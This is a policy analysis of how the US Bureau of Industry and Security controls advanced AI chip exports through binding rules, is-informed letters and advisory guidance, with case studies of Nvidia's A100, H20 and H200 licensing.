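# Binding Rules and Advisory Guidance in Export Controls on Advanced Chips: Effects on Predictability and Compliance

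## How chip export controls bind firms, and what guidance adds

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission for certain sales to foreign countries or foreign buyers. Since October 2022, the United States has applied them to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence, mainly to slow China's military modernization and surveillance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, grants or refuses licenses, and brings civil cases against violators, while the Justice Department brings criminal cases.

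BIS controls chips partly through binding instruments, whose breach is itself a violation. It also issues advisory guidance, such as answers to firms' questions, lists of warning signs, and announcements of what it will or won't enforce. This guidance creates no new legal duties, but chip sellers still read it closely. It is unclear how much a control's legal form affects what firms do.

### When a chip needs a license

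The binding rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They govern civilian goods, including "dual-use" goods that also have military uses. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that whether a firm needs a license generally depends on the item, the destination country, the end user and the end use.

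Controlled items have classification numbers. AI chips fall chiefly under 3A090, and computers and boards containing them under 4A090. (A server whose main classification lies elsewhere, because of its encryption for instance, gets the suffix ".z" if it contains such a chip.)

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts destinations into country groups. China is in Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo. The current list of destinations dates from BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule. Such a rule is binding and takes effect before the agency considers public comments on it. Since November 19, 2026, sellers have needed a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion, the movement of goods from their declared destination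 or user to a forbidden one. Buyers with a US parent company are exempt if the seller files reports. The rule also restored older license requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A sale can require a license because of who the buyer is, even if the destination alone would not require one. A seller needs a license to supply any company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company itself is located. This includes a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Ireland. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organizations to which exports need a license, and it usually refuses those licenses. Some uses can also trigger a license requirement even when the destination and buyer do not. These include military intelligence, weapons of mass destruction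 and, since November 2026, data centers that sell large amounts of computing to companies from D:5 countries or Macau.

The rules still apply to American goods after they leave the United States. Sending them from one foreign country to another (a "reexport") can require a license, as can transferring them between parties within one foreign country. The rules also cover chips that have never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rules, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or is made by a plant or machine that is itself such a product. The factories that make the leading AI chips, most of them in Taiwan, depend on American tools and design software, so the rules cover nearly the whole market. A distributor in Dubai who sells a Taiwanese-made AI server to a buyer in Kazakhstan, for example, needs a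 US license.

### Measuring a chip

Whether a chip counts as advanced is mostly arithmetic. The central measure is total processing performance (TPP), and the full definition stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip.

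MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations (multiplying two numbers and adding a third), in trillions per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers count each such computation as two operations. Bit length is the number of bits in the larger input to the multiplication. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP applies.

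Take the H100, a data-center chip from the American designer Nvidia. On its product page Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, with an asterisk. The asterisk matters, since a data sheet from Nvidia explains that such figures assume "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips zeros, and that the rate halves without it. BIS counts only the rate without sparsity. That leaves 1,979 trillion operations, a number that already includes the factor of 2, and

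1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

At 16 bits, the same chip performs half as many operations per second on numbers twice as long, so its TPP is the same. The main threshold in 3A090 is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that.

A chip can also qualify with a TPP of 1,600 if its performance density is 5.92 or more. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's logic dies made with modern non-planar transistors. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 on 270 square millimeters just meets the test. Without the density test, a designer could stay under a TPP of 4,800 by making small, efficient chips for buyers to use in larger numbers. A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker or less dense chips.

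An engineer with a data sheet can do nearly all of this in an afternoon. The exception is a note that excludes chips below 4,800 from both tiers if their makers neither design nor market them for data centers. Deciding whether a chip is marketed for data centers takes judgment, and two careful firms could disagree.

### Seven instruments, from statute to press statement

BIS speaks to firms through texts of very different weight. From the strongest to the weakest:

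| Instrument | Whom it binds | How it becomes public | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | BIS and everyone under US export jurisdiction | Congress publishes it | Congress amends or repeals it |
| Rule | Everyone dealing in items subject to the EAR | BIS publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal | BIS publishes another rule that suspends, amends or rescinds it |
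| License condition | The license holder, and others in the sale to whom the license assigns duties | Usually never, since license records are confidential by statute | The license expires, or BIS revises, suspends or revokes it |
| Is-informed letter | The company that receives it, for the items it lists | Only if the company or BIS discloses it | BIS withdraws it or replaces it with a rule |
| Advisory opinion | Nobody anew; it gives BIS's reading of the rules on the asker's facts | BIS answers the asker and posts some opinions without names | BIS changes its reading, or the rule behind it changes |
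| Guidance | Nobody anew | BIS posts it on its website | BIS posts something else or takes it down |
| Press statement | Nobody | BIS releases it to the press | A later statement, or a plain change of practice |

The first four differ more in reach than in force. In an is-informed letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notifies one company that it needs a license for stated items because BIS sees an unacceptable risk in where they might go. The letter is not published, but shipping in defiance of it is as much a violation as breaking a published rule. License conditions work similarly and can contain a lot of policy. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Sellers still have no right to a license, and applicants must meet terms published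 with the rule in the Federal Register. For example, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to US customers, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own remote users.

Ending a rule should take a formal act. In November 2025, BIS suspended a rule on companies owned by listed parties. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) named the five affected parts of the EAR and gave an end date of November 9, 2026. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 rule with worldwide license requirements for AI chips, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. For the eighteen months in between, the agency's practice differed from the text of the regulations.

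An example from that gap shows how guidance can clarify an existing duty. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a license to supply companies with Chinese parents, wherever those companies were located. The AI Diffusion Rule moved part of that requirement into its own worldwide license requirement. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in 2025 that it would stop enforcing the newer rule, exporters asked whether the older duty had lapsed too. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, BIS answered that it had not. The guidance did not change the requirement, but a firm that had relied on the 2025 announcement could now learn that it had been breaking the law for a year. BIS ended the page with directions for voluntary self-disclosure, in which a firm reports its own possible violation. It also told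 genuine data-center operators that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using the chips they already had.

Press statements carry the least authority, though they sometimes contain facts that appear nowhere else. The Bureau of Industry and Security disclosed in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the November 2026 rule. The disclosure has no legal effect, but it is useful to a company wondering whose views will shape the next rule.

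Rules and guidance also overlap in places. The EAR contain a supplement of "Know Your Customer" guidance that lists red flags, which are signs that goods may be going to a forbidden user, use or destination. BIS has added to that list by rule.

### Binding rules that can arrive without warning

The Administrative Procedure Act requires most American agencies to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before issuing a binding one, and it lets affected parties challenge the result in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's work under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rulemaking and judicial-review chapters (50 U.S.C. § 4821), with exceptions for penalty cases, where the accused keeps a right to a hearing. Courts can still hear constitutional claims. The President must give two committees of Congress advance notice of any amendment to the EAR, with the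 reasons for it, but no one is required to give exporters the same notice.

According to a volume from the National Academies Press, the Export Administration Act of 1979 already exempted the Commerce Department from the judicial-review provisions. BIS uses the exemption routinely, and in February 2025 it invoked it to correct a single entry in the control list.

Firms can therefore get little notice. On December 2, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) released a rule that tightened chip controls and required compliance with some parts that same day. The rule was published on December 5. The November 2026 rule went on public display on November 16 and took effect on November 19, with comments due by January 19, 2027.

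The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 comments on its first big chip rule, of October 2022, and replied to them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). One commenter thought the rule so complex that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and predicted that other firms would either break it unknowingly or "over-comply" by refusing lawful sales. Another said BIS had not seemed ready to advise the public on the rule just after publishing it. BIS rejected the complaint about complexity but simplified the calculation of total processing performance anyway, and it gave most of the 2023 changes a 30-day delay. It agreed that longer delays reduce confusion and improve compliance, but said that six months' warning in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking equipment and parts for supercomputers.

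That argument is good for a rule that forbids a purchase, but much weaker for a rule on how sellers check their customers, because due diligence can't be stockpiled.

The National Foreign Trade Council and five other associations, including those of the chipmakers and the manufacturers, complained to President Biden on January 13, 2025, the day BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule. Their letter, NFTC's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), protested that the agency was issuing long technical rules with no proposal or consultation, and was about to amend the December 2024 rule while comments on it were still open. It also objected to demands for immediate compliance, which fits the December rule better than the AI Diffusion Rule, most of whose provisions were not due to apply until May. The associations had an interest in delay, but they described the procedure accurately. BIS does not dispute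 their description and says the law allows the procedure.

Because of the exemption, BIS also has little reason to use guidance to avoid slow rulemaking procedures, as critics worry agencies do in most fields. If BIS prefers guidance, it is presumably because guidance is easier to reverse, requires no advance notice to Congress, and lets the agency explain how it interprets an existing rule.

### Knowledge and red flags

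Civil liability under the EAR is generally strict, so BIS does not have to prove intent. A firm that ships a controlled chip to China without a license violates the rules even if a clerk misread the classification, and the penalty can be a multiple of the sale's value. But in a criminal case, the Justice Department has to show willful or knowing misconduct.

Many of the controls on end users and end uses, by contrast, apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, so whether a civil violation occurred depends partly on the seller's state of mind. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025), another law firm's advisory, quotes the EAR's definition, which covers positive knowledge and also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts.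 General Prohibition 10 uses the same concept. It forbids almost any dealing in an item (selling, financing, storing, servicing) with knowledge that a violation connected with it has occurred or is about to occur.

Advisory guidance can affect a firm's liability by making it harder to deny knowledge. Suppose a distributor sells servers to a new trading company in a country that needs no license, and the trading company sends them on to China. The distributor is liable under an end-use control only if it had knowledge. Suppose also that BIS has published a list of red flags that includes a buyer with no history in the business and no data center able to run the machines. The distributor saw both facts and asked no questions. The list did not require it to ask, but makes it much harder to argue later that the facts looked innocent. If the distributor never read the list, a lawyer for BIS can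 ask why a company selling AI servers did not. BIS also considers the quality of a firm's compliance program when it sets a penalty, so the guidance bears on the penalty too, even under strict liability.

It is harder to say how often this happens. Morrison Foerster's guide to managing export risks finds that many of the alleged smuggling schemes prosecuted in 2025 involved red flags from BIS's May 2025 guidance, but much of that conduct began in 2022 or 2023. The match suggests that BIS described real smuggling methods well, but it does not show that the guidance gave anyone knowledge.

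According to Arnold & Porter, BIS warned in May 2025 that it might add foreign companies to the Entity List for helping to train certain Chinese AI models, even if they had broken no rules. Because a listing can cut off a company's access to American chips, foreign firms have a further reason to consider BIS's wishes as well as its rules.

### Why regulated firms follow advice

The best evidence on the general question comes from outside export control. For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), the Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo interviewed 135 people about guidance that firms were supposed to be free not to follow. He held the interviews between September 2016 and July 2017, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes each and without a fixed questionnaire, and asked each round of interviewees whom to see next. Career officials made up 26 percent of the interviewees, industry 48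 percent, and advocacy groups and unions 19 percent. Nearly half were experts on the Environmental Protection Agency or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The rest specialized in workplace safety, energy, agriculture, aviation, health programs or banking.

Parrillo found that firms often face overwhelming practical pressure to follow guidance, and that agencies sometimes apply it rigidly. He also found that one can predict where the pressure will be strong. Officials who refuse exceptions often do so because competitors would complain of favoritism or because the agency lacks the staff to evaluate each request, and seldom out of bad faith.

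He traces the pressure to four features of a regulatory scheme. The first is pre-approval. A firm that needs an agency's permission to sell will try to learn what the agency wants, especially if the product is vital to the firm, the criteria are vague, a second application is costly or the agency can take its time. A former senior FDA official advised drug makers to find out what the agency wants, then "do it and don't argue". The second is a long relationship under rules so complicated that every firm eventually breaks some of them. Banks are the clearest case, and a former Federal Reserve official advised them never to tell an examiner that something "was only guidance", because they would need the examiner's goodwill when they made a real mistake. The third is the presence of compliance officers inside the firm, whose training and careers incline them to stay on good terms with the regulator.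 The fourth is the threat of enforcement after the fact, which grows with the odds of detection, the cost of the proceeding (win or lose), the odds of losing and the size of the sanction.

Guidance is weak where these are weak. Parrillo's examples include most employers under workplace-safety law, who by one common estimate can expect an inspection about once every seventy years, and polluters who discharge into protected waters without ever applying for a permit.

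Parrillo chose none of his interviewees for their knowledge of export controls, so his findings apply to exporters only by analogy. The analogy is close for a large chip designer, which needs licenses for some of its most valuable sales, deals with BIS repeatedly, employs compliance staff and faces strict liability. Such a firm also sees little of how BIS uses its discretion. One commenter on the October 2022 rule asked BIS to release figures on applications that were pending, returned without action or approved with restrictive conditions. BIS replied that a statute requires it to withhold much licensing information. Parrillo writes that guidance becomes "like water in the desert" for applicants facing that kind of uncertainty.

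The analogy is weaker further down the supply chain. A reseller that only sells where no license is needed has no application pending and may never deal with BIS at all. A front company set up to buy one batch of servers has no relationship to protect and no compliance officer, and it expects to be gone before anyone investigates. It looks much like the polluter without a permit. So if guidance gets its power from the four features, advice from BIS should work best on the firms least likely to smuggle. Those firms can pass on some of the pressure by demanding certificates and site visits from their customers, but that depends on the customers answering honestly.

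These findings are limited because Parrillo recorded what people said about incentives and did not measure how many firms complied. In addition, 58 of the 100 interviewees outside government were former agency officials, who may remember their agencies as more influential than they were.

Firms need no pressure to follow guidance that relaxes a rule. Parrillo notes that in other fields, the people the rule was meant to protect can ask a court to strike down such guidance if the agency treats it as binding. The 2018 act mostly prevents such suits over export controls. A chip seller that relies on a promise of non-enforcement is therefore mostly protected from third-party challenges, but BIS could still enforce the rule if its policy or leadership changes.

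### Predictability and compliance

Predictability and compliance are the two outcomes that matter in comparing binding and advisory controls. *Predictability* is a firm's ability to tell in advance what BIS will require of it, and it has three parts. Notice is how far ahead a firm learns of a duty, clarity is whether a firm that knows its own facts can work out from the text what is required, and stability is how long that answer lasts. A control can easily have one of these without the others. The TPP threshold is very clear, for example, but the rules that set and revise it have given firms anywhere from months of notice to none.

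*Compliance* means that firms get the licenses they need, follow the license conditions and refuse prohibited sales. Penalties are a poor measure of compliance because they come years after the conduct, and their number depends on how many investigators BIS has and where it sends them. A firm that turns down a lawful sale out of caution does not increase compliance; this is the over-compliance that the 2022 commenter feared. A firm that ignores advice but breaks no rule has still complied, though ignoring the advice may be unwise.

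## Letters to single companies: Nvidia's A100, H100, H20 and H200

On August 26, 2022, the US government told Nvidia that, effective immediately, it needed a license to send its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia. The A100 was Nvidia's leading data-center chip, and the H100 was about to replace it. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, learned that it needed a license for its MI250. BIS imposed these requirements through unpublished is-informed letters, which bind only the companies that receive them.

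BIS's power to send such letters comes from the EAR's end-use controls, many of which depend on what the seller knows. Once BIS gives a company "specific notice" of an unacceptable risk, the company needs a license regardless of what it knows about its customers. An official can give the notice orally if a signed letter follows within two working days. Under the regulations, a company that has not received a letter must still obey the underlying control, a provision that later mattered for the H20.

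### From letter to rule in six weeks

The public learned of the 2022 letters mainly because Nvidia had to tell its investors. In a securities filing on August 31, the company warned that about $400 million of expected quarterly sales was at risk. It said the government's reason was that the chips might go to military users in China or Russia. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips. The Commerce Department told reporters that it couldn't yet describe specific policy changes, but that it was acting to keep American technology out of China's military modernization and human rights abuses. This confirmed the direction of policy but gave other chip designers no numerical threshold, so they had only Nvidia's paraphrase to work from.

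Within a week, BIS adjusted the terms to let Nvidia continue the work in China needed to finish developing the H100. It also let the company support American customers' A100s there until March 2023 and ship orders through its Hong Kong facility until September 2023.

On October 7, 2022, BIS issued the general rule, which created classification 3A090 and required a license for any company's chip that reached 4,800 on the agency's performance measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The A100 meets both thresholds, because it performs 624 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives 624 × 8 = 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 GB/s. For the six weeks before the rule, the letters had been the only control on these chips.

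Once the thresholds were public, Nvidia could design chips to meet them. By November 2022 it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 GB/s, and the H800 followed on the same principle. BIS ended this workaround in October 2023 by replacing the link-speed test with one for performance density. The new rule was due to take effect on November 17, but on October 23 the government informed Nvidia that the requirements already applied to its most powerful data-center chips, which cut the company's notice by more than three weeks.

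### The H20, a chip designed to the threshold

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. It performs 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. Its die measures about 814 square millimeters, which makes its performance density 2.9. The lower tier of the control, 3A090.b, begins at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20's TPP is 32 points, or 1.3%, below the first threshold, and its density is about 9% below the 3.2 required for the second. Nvidia must have designed the chip to stay under these limits.

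BIS had set no limit on how fast such a chip could read its own memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 very fast memory. Memory often limits the speed of inference, the running of a trained model, because a language model writes one small piece of text at a time and the chip has to read much of the model from memory for each piece. The H20 reads 4,000 GB/s, and the H100 reads 3,350 GB/s. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wrote in April 2025 that the H20 was 20 percent faster than the banned H100 at inference, which almost exactly matches its advantage in memory speed.

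IFP argued that selling the H20 to large Chinese companies was probably already illegal. Section 744.23 of the EAR requires a license for many chips below the 3A090 thresholds if they are going into a "supercomputer" in China. The EAR define a supercomputer as a system that can perform 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second (or half that at 64 bits) within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a large house. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s reach that level. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered some 1.3 million of them, worth over $16 billion. To stay legal, the three companies would have had to spread the chips over about 500 separate data centers, even though AI work benefits greatly from having chips close together.

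IFP's count depends on which of the H20's 32-bit rates is used. The figure of 2,700 chips fits the faster mode, which does 74 trillion operations per second at reduced precision. At the ordinary rate of 44 trillion, the limit would be about 4,500 chips. IFP's conclusion would still hold, because the buyers would have needed almost 290 data centers.

The evidence about past conduct was weaker. Tencent had reported training a large model, possibly on H20s, and IFP calculated that training it on a cluster below the supercomputer limit would have taken at least four months. IFP therefore guessed that Tencent had used a larger cluster, but Tencent never disclosed how long the training took.

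The harder legal question was whether Nvidia had the knowledge that the supercomputer control requires of a seller. IFP proposed two letters that BIS could send to supply that knowledge. An is-informed letter would stop the sales at once. In a "red flag" letter, BIS would warn Nvidia that the orders looked suspicious but would not require a license. Nvidia would then have a duty to investigate and could hardly claim ignorance afterwards. The second letter is advisory in form, but it might have had nearly the same effect on a company with this much to lose.

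BIS chose to require a license, and the government informed Nvidia on April 9, 2025, the same day NPR reported that the White House had dropped its plans to restrict the H20. On April 14, the government told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia's filing the next day described a requirement covering the H20 and any other chip matching its memory bandwidth, link speed, "or combination thereof". IFP added a note to its piece saying that the government had found H20 exports to violate the supercomputer restrictions. Nvidia reported only that the government had told it the requirement addressed the risk of the chips being used in supercomputers. BIS therefore never publicly settled whether the earlier sales were lawful.

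Nvidia warned of up to $5.5 billion in charges for H20 inventory and purchase commitments but recorded $4.5 billion. AMD, which faced a similar requirement for its MI308, expected charges of up to $800 million.

The policy lasted about three months. In mid-July 2025, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licenses for the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to trade talks in which the United States wanted Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales in China. The license requirement stayed in place, and BIS published no new rule. It changed only how it would respond to license applications. Nvidia still sold few H20s in China because Chinese regulators questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

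### Are letters a good way to control chips?

One argument for letters is that they give buyers little time to stockpile, which was also BIS's reason for giving little notice of its 2022 rule. According to IFP, news of the December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside an AI processor, leaked almost six months early, and the Chinese company Huawei bought a year's supply. IFP also notes that the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before BIS blocked it. A letter takes effect on the day it arrives, and BIS can aim it at a few products and amend it within a week, as it did in 2022.

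The H20 case supports only part of this argument. The April letter stopped a pending order of 1.3 million chips, but by IFP's estimate Chinese companies already had roughly a million H20s. Rumors of a ban had circulated for months, and some of the order may have been an attempt to buy chips before a ban took effect. The letter also surprised Nvidia, which was left with chips it had built only for the Chinese market.

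A letter binds only the company that receives it, so in 2022 a third American company with a chip like the A100 could have gone on selling it until October. Investors, server makers and foreign governments have to rely on what the recipient of a letter chooses or is obliged to disclose about it, and a private company may have to disclose nothing. As late as May 2026, when BIS published guidance on sales to Chinese-owned firms abroad, Nvidia said that a letter already bound it.

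The wording is also unclear, even to the recipient. A designer can check a chip against a TPP threshold from a data sheet, but not against a "combination" of memory bandwidth and link speed equal to the H20's, because nobody outside the government knows how to combine the two. A higher speed on one might be allowed if the other is lower, or both might have to stay below the H20's. In practice, a designer would have to ask BIS, and its answer would set the threshold.

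Critics also object that letters invite bargaining, and the events of summer 2025 are good evidence for this. BIS can withdraw a letter, or start granting licenses under it, without publishing a Federal Register notice or giving Congress the advance explanation it receives for an amendment to the EAR. But a published rule does not prevent a president from trading chip sales for something else. The H200 is an example, because the bargain came before the rule.

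### The published rule for the H200

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. The published rules had covered it since its launch, and under them the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed license applications for China with a presumption of denial. In December 2025, after a summit with President Xi, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the chip. BIS published the rule implementing this on January 15, 2026, and it took effect the same day.

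The switch to case-by-case review applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. The second figure is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, the quantity missing from the earlier thresholds when Nvidia designed the H20. Five chips show where the limits fall, on their makers' specifications:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
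|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS named the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and it seems to have set the limit just above the MI325X. The B200, which is from Blackwell, the generation after the H200's, is still subject to the presumption of denial.

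An applicant whose chips are below the limits must also supply nine certifications or promise to deliver them before export. Otherwise, BIS goes back to presuming denial. Several of the certifications concern American supply. The applicant must report how many units it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States, and show that sales to China won't delay any American order for its advanced chips or divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

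The capacity condition is very hard to prove because it requires a claim about what a factory in Taiwan would have made without the Chinese order. IFP argued in 2025 that Nvidia could sell every chip it could get made, so each chip built for China displaced one for another customer. The H200 and the Blackwell chips come from closely related production lines at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. If IFP's description still held in 2026, Nvidia would probably have to rely on chips already in stock to make the certification.

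Other conditions concern the buyer. Military users, weapons users and companies on the Entity List may not receive the chips or use them remotely. The Chinese buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens its customers. If it rents out computing, the applicant must list any intended remote users from China and seven other destinations, including Russia and Iran. Unless BIS agrees, the buyer may not share the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any model trained on the chips with anyone not disclosed in the license.

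Finally, an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States on their way to China. They incur a 25 percent tariff on entry, which Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes as part of the same arrangement. This route gives the government a legal advantage because a tariff on imports is a familiar kind of tax. The Export Control Reform Act's ban on fees for license applications and the Constitution's ban on taxing exports had cast doubt on the 15 percent deal of 2025.

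The cap on volume, at half of American shipments, needs an example. BIS measures those shipments in total TPP, from the chip's first commercial sale in the United States to the date of the application. Suppose that Nvidia has shipped 1,000,000 H200s to American customers. Their combined TPP is

1,000,000 × 15,832 = 15.832 billion,

and half of that is 7.916 billion, or 500,000 H200s. If 350,000 have already gone to China, a new license can cover at most 150,000. Another 200,000 American sales would raise the ceiling by 100,000 at the next application. Because the count runs from the chip's launch and not from year to year, an older chip that has sold well in America starts with a large allowance, and a brand-new one starts with none.

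Even this calculation is ambiguous. In its introduction to the rule, BIS counts the product shipped, while in the certification it counts TPP. The two measures agree for a single model, but they might differ if an application covers several models and the seller pools them, using the allowance left by weaker chips to ship stronger ones. (The certification refers to "the same advanced computing commodities", which suggests that BIS meant to prevent pooling.) It is also unclear whether a distributor should count its own American sales or the manufacturer's. Finally, the summary at the top of the rule limits it to chips on sale in the United States when BIS published it, but the amended regulations do not repeat this condition, so a company with a new chip in 2027 would need to ask which version applies.

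BIS also kept some power to act by letter. It can disqualify a testing laboratory "at any time and for any reason" through a letter to an exporter or a notice on its website. The exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it tells BIS that it has chosen another qualified laboratory. Access to review under a published, binding rule can therefore depend on an unpublished letter to one firm.

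### Public criteria and private decisions

Companies could learn much more from the January rule than from the April 2025 letter. Any chip designer could read the limits, and any buyer could see what information it would have to hand over. But companies still could not tell whether an application that met every condition would succeed. The new policy was more generous than the old presumption of denial, but its outcomes were harder to predict, because sellers had previously been able to be fairly sure of a refusal.

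License records are normally confidential, but on November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish data on applications by Nvidia and AMD. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gives the period as December 2025 through May 2026, which starts some weeks before the rule. Tencent's share was 150,000 chips, Alibaba's 75,000, Baidu's 43,000 and the carmaker BYD's 4,000.

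About 26 percent of the requested chips had therefore been approved. This figure should not be read as a success rate, because some of the other applications may have been pending and several may have competed for the same supply. The cap would probably have blocked part of the total in any case, because the two companies would have needed American sales of 6.8 million chips of the same kinds to send all 3.4 million.

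All four buyers are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The January rule excludes "military end users", but the EAR define that term separately, and being on the Pentagon's list does not by itself meet the definition. An exporter that read the conditions cautiously might have turned Alibaba away and lost a sale that BIS was willing to license. The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to sell through intermediaries that might be fronts for chip smuggling, which is an allegation about the applications and not a finding that chips were diverted.

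The pace of H200 approvals at BIS seems to have depended on the person in charge. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the agency, pressed staff to speed them up. A company could not have learned this from the Federal Register, but firms with good contacts in Washington tend to find out such things, which gives Nvidia an advantage over a smaller exporter with the same chip and paperwork.

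### From license to delivery

An export license doesn't guarantee a sale. The Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 by July 2026, but Kessler told the House committee that month that "very few shipments" had taken place and called the quantity trivial (ChinaTechNews.com, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

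The main obstacle by then was Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American chips. In August, it began allowing H200s in under its own import licenses, decided case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, each of which had to keep most of the H200s the United States allowed it outside the mainland. Keeping them in Hong Kong would satisfy both governments, because Hong Kong is outside the mainland but counts as part of China under the EAR. Keeping them in a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia would not, because BIS still presumes denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China.

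Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026. On November 17, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors, without giving a reason, that shipments had stopped and that the company's forecast included no more. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, and that several big internet companies had received around 10,000 each.

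These numbers are hard to reconcile. If the stored chips were part of the $2.4 billion, they would have cost $4,000 apiece, but an H200 sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales, or perhaps the estimate is too high. Either way, far fewer chips had reached Chinese data centers legally than BIS had approved, though smugglers supplied others. The low volume is thus poor evidence that the conditions of the January rule worked, because Beijing stopped most of the chips before those conditions were tested much.

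### A role for Congress

The AI Overwatch Act, whose main Senate sponsor is Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, would take part of the licensing decision away from BIS. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bill would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. For other advanced chips, Congress would have 30 days to block a license. The bill also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers.

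The bar on Blackwell chips would be the most stable control in this history, since neither a letter nor a trade deal could lift it while the statute stood. The 30-day window would reduce predictability by adding a second discretionary decision after BIS had made the first. Congress has a similar power over foreign arms sales but has never stopped one with a resolution of disapproval, so the window might mostly bring delay and publicity. The publicity could still matter to exporters, who now see almost nothing of how BIS decides.

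In 2025, Nvidia lobbied successfully, with White House support, to keep a related measure called the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defense bill. Its position seems to have changed by December 2026, when Banks complained at a Senate hearing that the company now supported what it had paid lobbyists to fight. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the AI Overwatch Act and two other export-control bills to the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. The negotiated text, released on December 8, contains all three, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The bill was not yet law as of December 9, when the House Rules Committee was due to take it up before final votes in both chambers.

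## Rules left unenforced: the AI Diffusion Rule and the 50 percent ownership rule

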